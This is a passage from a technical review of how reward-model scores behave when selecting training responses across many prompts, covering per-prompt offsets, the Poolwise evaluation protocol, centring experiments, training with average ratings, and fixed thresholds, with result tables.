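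The formula also allocates the most samples to problems that the language model can hardly solve. At $p=0.001$, the full 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including a correct answer, and a rule based on expected gain would use most of them on other problems. $C$ is only the probability that the samples include a correct answer. Ma and colleagues choose the final answer by the highest uncalibrated score, so they can select a wrong answer even when the samples include a correct one.

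## Selecting responses from a pool that spans many prompts

Best-of-n keeps one response for every prompt, even if all the responses to that prompt are poor. A developer collecting training data may prefer to drop the poor ones by selecting the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates both approaches with five prompts, four responses to each, and five responses to select in total. Taking the best response to each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall replaces the 0.6 with a second response to the third prompt, which scores 0.7, and leaves the fifth prompt with no response. This is an improvement only if a response scoring 0.7 on the third prompt is better than one scoring 0.6 on the fifth.

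### How developers filter data by reward

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) train a language model on its own highest-scoring response to each prompt. They avoid comparing scores across prompts partly because reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

Other pipelines apply one threshold to every prompt. *FineInstructions* (2026) keeps synthetic questions and answers that a small judge model scores at least 4 out of 5. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses a threshold of 0.7 in its example. For preference pairs, it requires the chosen response to score above the threshold and the rejected one below it. Suppose two responses score 0.75 and 0.65. If the judge scored both 0.1 higher, the toolkit would drop the pair for lack of contrast, even though the gap would be the same.

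Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, filtered whole prompts. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to generate 64 responses to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts and scored the responses with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They kept a prompt if its rejected response was above the median in both length and reward, and if the reward gap between the two responses was below the median. Training with DPO on the 4,538 prompts that passed gave a length-adjusted win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4% for training on all 20,000.

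A prompt offset changes the rejected response's reward but not its length or the reward gap. For each filter, the table shows what share of the remaining prompts GPT-4 judged low-quality or unsafe.

| Filter | Low-quality prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 12.3% |
| Reward of the rejected response | 7.9% | 0.04% |
| Length of the rejected response | 14.5% | 0.02% |
| Reward gap | 26.5% | 8.1% |
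| All three | 0% | 0% |

The filter that depends on the offset removed low-quality prompts most effectively, so ArmoRM's score levels evidently contain information about prompts. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't show how much the reward level contributed, because all three filters were used together and Yu and colleagues chose the cut-offs after trying several.

### The Poolwise protocol

The performance of a trained model is an indirect measure of a filter, because it also depends on the training method and the test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure the selected data directly, with a protocol called Poolwise. It takes a pool of responses with reward scores and a separate quality label $u_i$ for each response. It then keeps the $K$ responses with the highest scores, where $K$ is a fixed share $q$ of the pool, and calculates their average quality:

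$$U_q=\frac1K\sum_{i\in S_q}u_i,$$

where $S_q$ is the selected set. The protocol reports pair accuracy within prompts separately.

The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer's validation set, each with four responses that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Keeping 30% of these 1,512 responses leaves 454. Choosing them at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing the highest-rated responses gives 3.73. Choosing by reward score gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33 across six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

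If two scoring methods select sets $A$ and $B$ of the same size, the responses in both sets cancel from the difference in quality. This leaves

$$U(B)-U(A)=\frac{|B\setminus A|}{K}\big(\bar u_{B\setminus A}-\bar u_{A\setminus B}\big),$$

the share of responses exchanged times the quality gap between those that enter and those that leave.

The protocol also separates two reasons why a selection falls short of the best possible one. Suppose a developer keeps two of four responses. From highest to lowest reward score, prompt A's responses have ratings of 4 and 2, and prompt B's have ratings of 3 and 4, so the reward model has misordered B's responses. If the model selects both of A's responses, the average rating is 3. Replacing A's second response with B's first raises it to 3.5, the most that changing the prompt offsets could achieve. Reaching the best possible average of 4 also requires ordering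 B's responses correctly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call the first shortfall allocation headroom and the second ordering headroom.

For the six reward models, allocation headroom was 0.36 to 0.48 rating points and ordering headroom was only 0.035 to 0.055. These figures overstate the possible gain from better offsets because the calculation uses the ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. Random errors in the ratings therefore inflate the result, and the calculation can avoid prompts where the reward model made mistakes.

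### Subtracting the average of reference responses

The first experiment tests the effect of removing each prompt's average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve new responses to each prompt with two small language models, then subtracted the average reward of these responses from the scores of the prompt's four rated responses. The subtraction did not change the order of responses within any prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected set for all six reward models.

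| Reward model | Trained on | Share exchanged | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | Preferences | 0.50 | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | Preferences | 0.50 | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | Preferences | 0.38 | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 0.28 | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
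| URM | Ratings | 0.31 | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| DPA | Ratings | 0.23 | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

For Skywork-Reward-V2, the formula gives $0.50\times(2.65-3.31)=-0.33$. The model's advantage over random selection fell from 0.45 points to 0.11 after the subtraction. The 95% intervals for all six changes lie below zero, and the losses appeared at every selection rate tested, from 10% to 70%. Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse sets, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. WildReward, which learned from user reactions, lost 0.17 points.

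The preference-trained models lost at least as much as most of the rating-trained ones, even though their training loss does not constrain the prompt offsets, so their offsets must contain useful information about quality. It is hard to compare the two groups further because the models differ in many other ways, and the training data of ArmoRM and DPA included HelpSteer.

Results on other data mostly agree. On RoSE, where the label is the share of key facts a news summary includes, selected quality fell clearly for four models and slightly for one, and rose insignificantly for ArmoRM. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, the pass rate of the selected set fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On half of IFEval's prompts, all six candidate responses passed or all six failed, so a filter can improve the pass rate there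 only by favouring some prompts over others.

The reference responses are an imperfect baseline, partly because they were two to three times as long as the rated ones. The loss in quality also depended on which model wrote them. For Skywork-Reward-V2, using six references from Phi-3.5-mini reduced the loss from 0.33 to 0.26 points. But subtracting the average score of the prompt's other rated responses instead also lowered quality, by 0.14 to 0.21 points across the six models.

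Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only part of the reference average, choosing the fraction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case except one, where it was 0.1. The earlier simple model of offsets suggests subtracting more, because some of the variation between prompts is error. However, that model assumes score differences within a prompt contain no error. If they are about as unreliable as differences between prompts, both should shrink by the same factor, which leaves the order of the pool unchanged.

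On HelpSteer2, subtracting the average score of a prompt's two responses lowered the average human rating of the top 30% for all six models, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. This was despite average ratings hardly differing between prompts, which might be expected to favour centring. The overall rank correlation with the ratings did improve slightly for four of the models. One reason for the lower ratings is that the average of two scores is a noisy estimate of an offset. If half the variance in scores comes from offsets, subtracting the other response's score adds as much noise as it removes. A good response can also drop out of the top 30% because the other response to its prompt is good too.

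### Training on correct, shuffled or missing averages

The second experiment tests whether training can improve the offsets. For $n$ responses to a prompt with scores $r_j$, ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j=r_j-h_j$, the squared-error loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

A prompt offset doesn't change the first part. The second compares the prompt's average score with its average rating and therefore anchors the offset.

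Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three matched versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used both parts of the loss, another shuffled the average ratings among prompts, and the third left out the second part of the loss. They started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and trained each version five times, with the same settings and order of data. The table gives results on 1,123 new prompts, where random selection would average 2.85.

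| Average ratings in training | 1.7B: selected helpfulness | 1.7B: pair accuracy | 0.6B: selected helpfulness | 0.6B: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Left out | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

With 1.7 billion parameters, including correct averages raised the helpfulness of selected responses by 0.118 compared with leaving averages out, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. The version with correct averages did better in all five training runs at both sizes, but it had lower pair accuracy. A developer who chose between the two versions by pair accuracy, the measure ordinary reward model benchmarks use, would pick the one that selects worse data.

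The model without averages achieved about three quarters of the correct version's improvement over random selection. Some of that improvement came from choosing well within prompts, and some came from the model's offsets. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on HelpSteer2 pairs and tested them on HelpSteer. For the model without averages, subtracting the reference average lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses from 3.18 to 3.02, even though its loss did not anchor the offsets.

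That experiment also included a Bradley-Terry model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the selected sets averaged 3.222 with correct averages, 3.162 without averages and 3.042 with Bradley-Terry training. Training with correct averages scored 0.180 higher than Bradley-Terry, but only 0.060 higher than training without averages. The remaining 0.120 is the difference between training without averages and Bradley-Terry, and both of those losses leave offsets free. The Bradley-Terry model learned from preferences instead of rating gaps and had its own training settings, and either difference may have affected the offsets it learned.

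Comparisons between responses to different prompts could also fix the offsets. Such a comparison depends on $r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)$, which changes if different offsets are added to the two prompts' rewards. If these comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant remains free for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons with a reward model in place of human annotators. Comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model when the two responses were similar in quality. But Sun and colleagues evaluated the results by best-of-n selection within each prompt, so their tests don't show whether comparisons across prompts improve pooled selection. Human annotators would also need a common standard for comparing, say, a poem with a proof.

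### How much scores should vary between prompts

The between-prompt variance share, the fraction of total variance that lies between prompts, is a rough measure of a model's offsets. It is much higher for reward models than for human ratings, where it is near zero on HelpSteer2 and 0.26 on HelpSteer.

The gap on HelpSteer may be smaller than it looks. Only one person rated each response, and random errors in ratings increase the variance within prompts. Correcting for this raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the ratings. This correction can't explain the gap on HelpSteer2, where the uncorrected human share is near zero. HelpSteer2's annotators did distinguish between prompts when rating complexity, for which the share was 0.63.

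Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with the same general instruction and rescored the original responses. Scores for responses to the same original prompt still clustered together, probably because those responses share a topic and style. But the correlation between average reward scores and average human ratings on HelpSteer, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the offsets therefore seems to depend on how well the responses fit their prompt.

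A scorer whose variance share is close to the human one doesn't necessarily select good responses. Applying an increasing function to all scores can change the share without changing which responses a filter keeps. Among nine scorers on HelpSteer, the one with the lowest share and the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy both selected sets 0.04 to 0.09 points worse than the best scorer's.

### Thresholds on new data

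Keeping a fixed share of a pool determines how much data remains, but with a fixed threshold that amount can vary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds for six reward models so that each kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer. With those thresholds, five of the models kept about half of HelpSteer2. The sixth, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward, kept 32% or 33%, depending on which half of HelpSteer they had used to set the threshold.

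The kept responses had an average rating of 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2, close to the 3.17 to 3.34 on the other half of HelpSteer. But the share rated below 2 was higher, at 3.4% to 8.5% on HelpSteer2 compared with 0.4% to 3.1% on the data used to set the thresholds. A developer who needs to limit the number of bad responses should therefore label a sample of the new data before relying on an old threshold.

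In Yu and colleagues' experiments, too, the same thresholds kept different shares of prompts in different settings. Thresholds that kept 23% of prompts when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses kept 44% when a 70-billion-parameter model did. The larger model probably wrote better responses. The researchers also sampled 32 responses per prompt from it instead of 64, which makes the worst response less extreme and the reward gap smaller. When the smaller model wrote new prompts in the style of the filtered ones, 94% passed the same thresholds.

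### Correcting scores with a few labels

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether labels could improve the offsets without new training. They fitted several corrections to half of the HelpSteer prompts and tested them on the other half. The main correction is a linear version of the map described earlier that takes a prompt's mean score as an input. It predicts a response's rating using separate weights for the average score of the prompt's reference responses and for the response's deviation from that average. Compared with raw scores, it changed the helpfulness of the selected responses by between −0.011 and +0.018 points. The largest gain from any correction was 0.024, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.051.

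These results don't rule out a small benefit. Each half contained only about 189 prompts, and the intervals for some corrections extend to gains of 0.05 or 0.06, about half the gain from correct averages in training. The results do suggest that the raw scores already combine the two parts fairly well for this dataset.

The same test included predictors that used only one part of the score. For both Skywork models, selecting by the prompt's reference average alone, which ignores the response, gave better results than selecting by the response's deviation from that average, which ignores differences between prompts. With Skywork-Reward-V2, the selected sets averaged 3.05 using the reference average, 2.94 using the deviation, and 3.28 using raw scores.

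### From selected data to trained models

A higher average rating doesn't necessarily make better training data. After centring, the selected set contained 28 to 91 more responses, out of 454, from the third of prompts with the worst-rated candidates. Selecting by raw score therefore raises the average rating partly by leaving out prompts that language models answer badly, and a developer may want to train on those prompts.

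Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran one preliminary test of the effect on training. They filtered a pool once by raw scores and once by centred scores, and the two sets shared slightly less than half of their data. They then applied preference training to a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each set. Both trained models won 50% to 51% of comparisons with the original model, and neither clearly beat the other.

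This test was very unlikely to detect a difference, because neither model clearly improved on the original and better filtering therefore had no gain to increase. The two judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge reached the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%.

The large gains in Yu and colleagues' experiments show that filtering prompts can matter a great deal, but the experiments compared filtered with unfiltered data and did not compare better offsets with worse ones. The evidence that correct averages improve selection is also limited to reward models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and two related sets of ratings. A direct test would train language models on data selected by the versions with and without average ratings, using the same number of examples and a training method that already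 produces a clear improvement.
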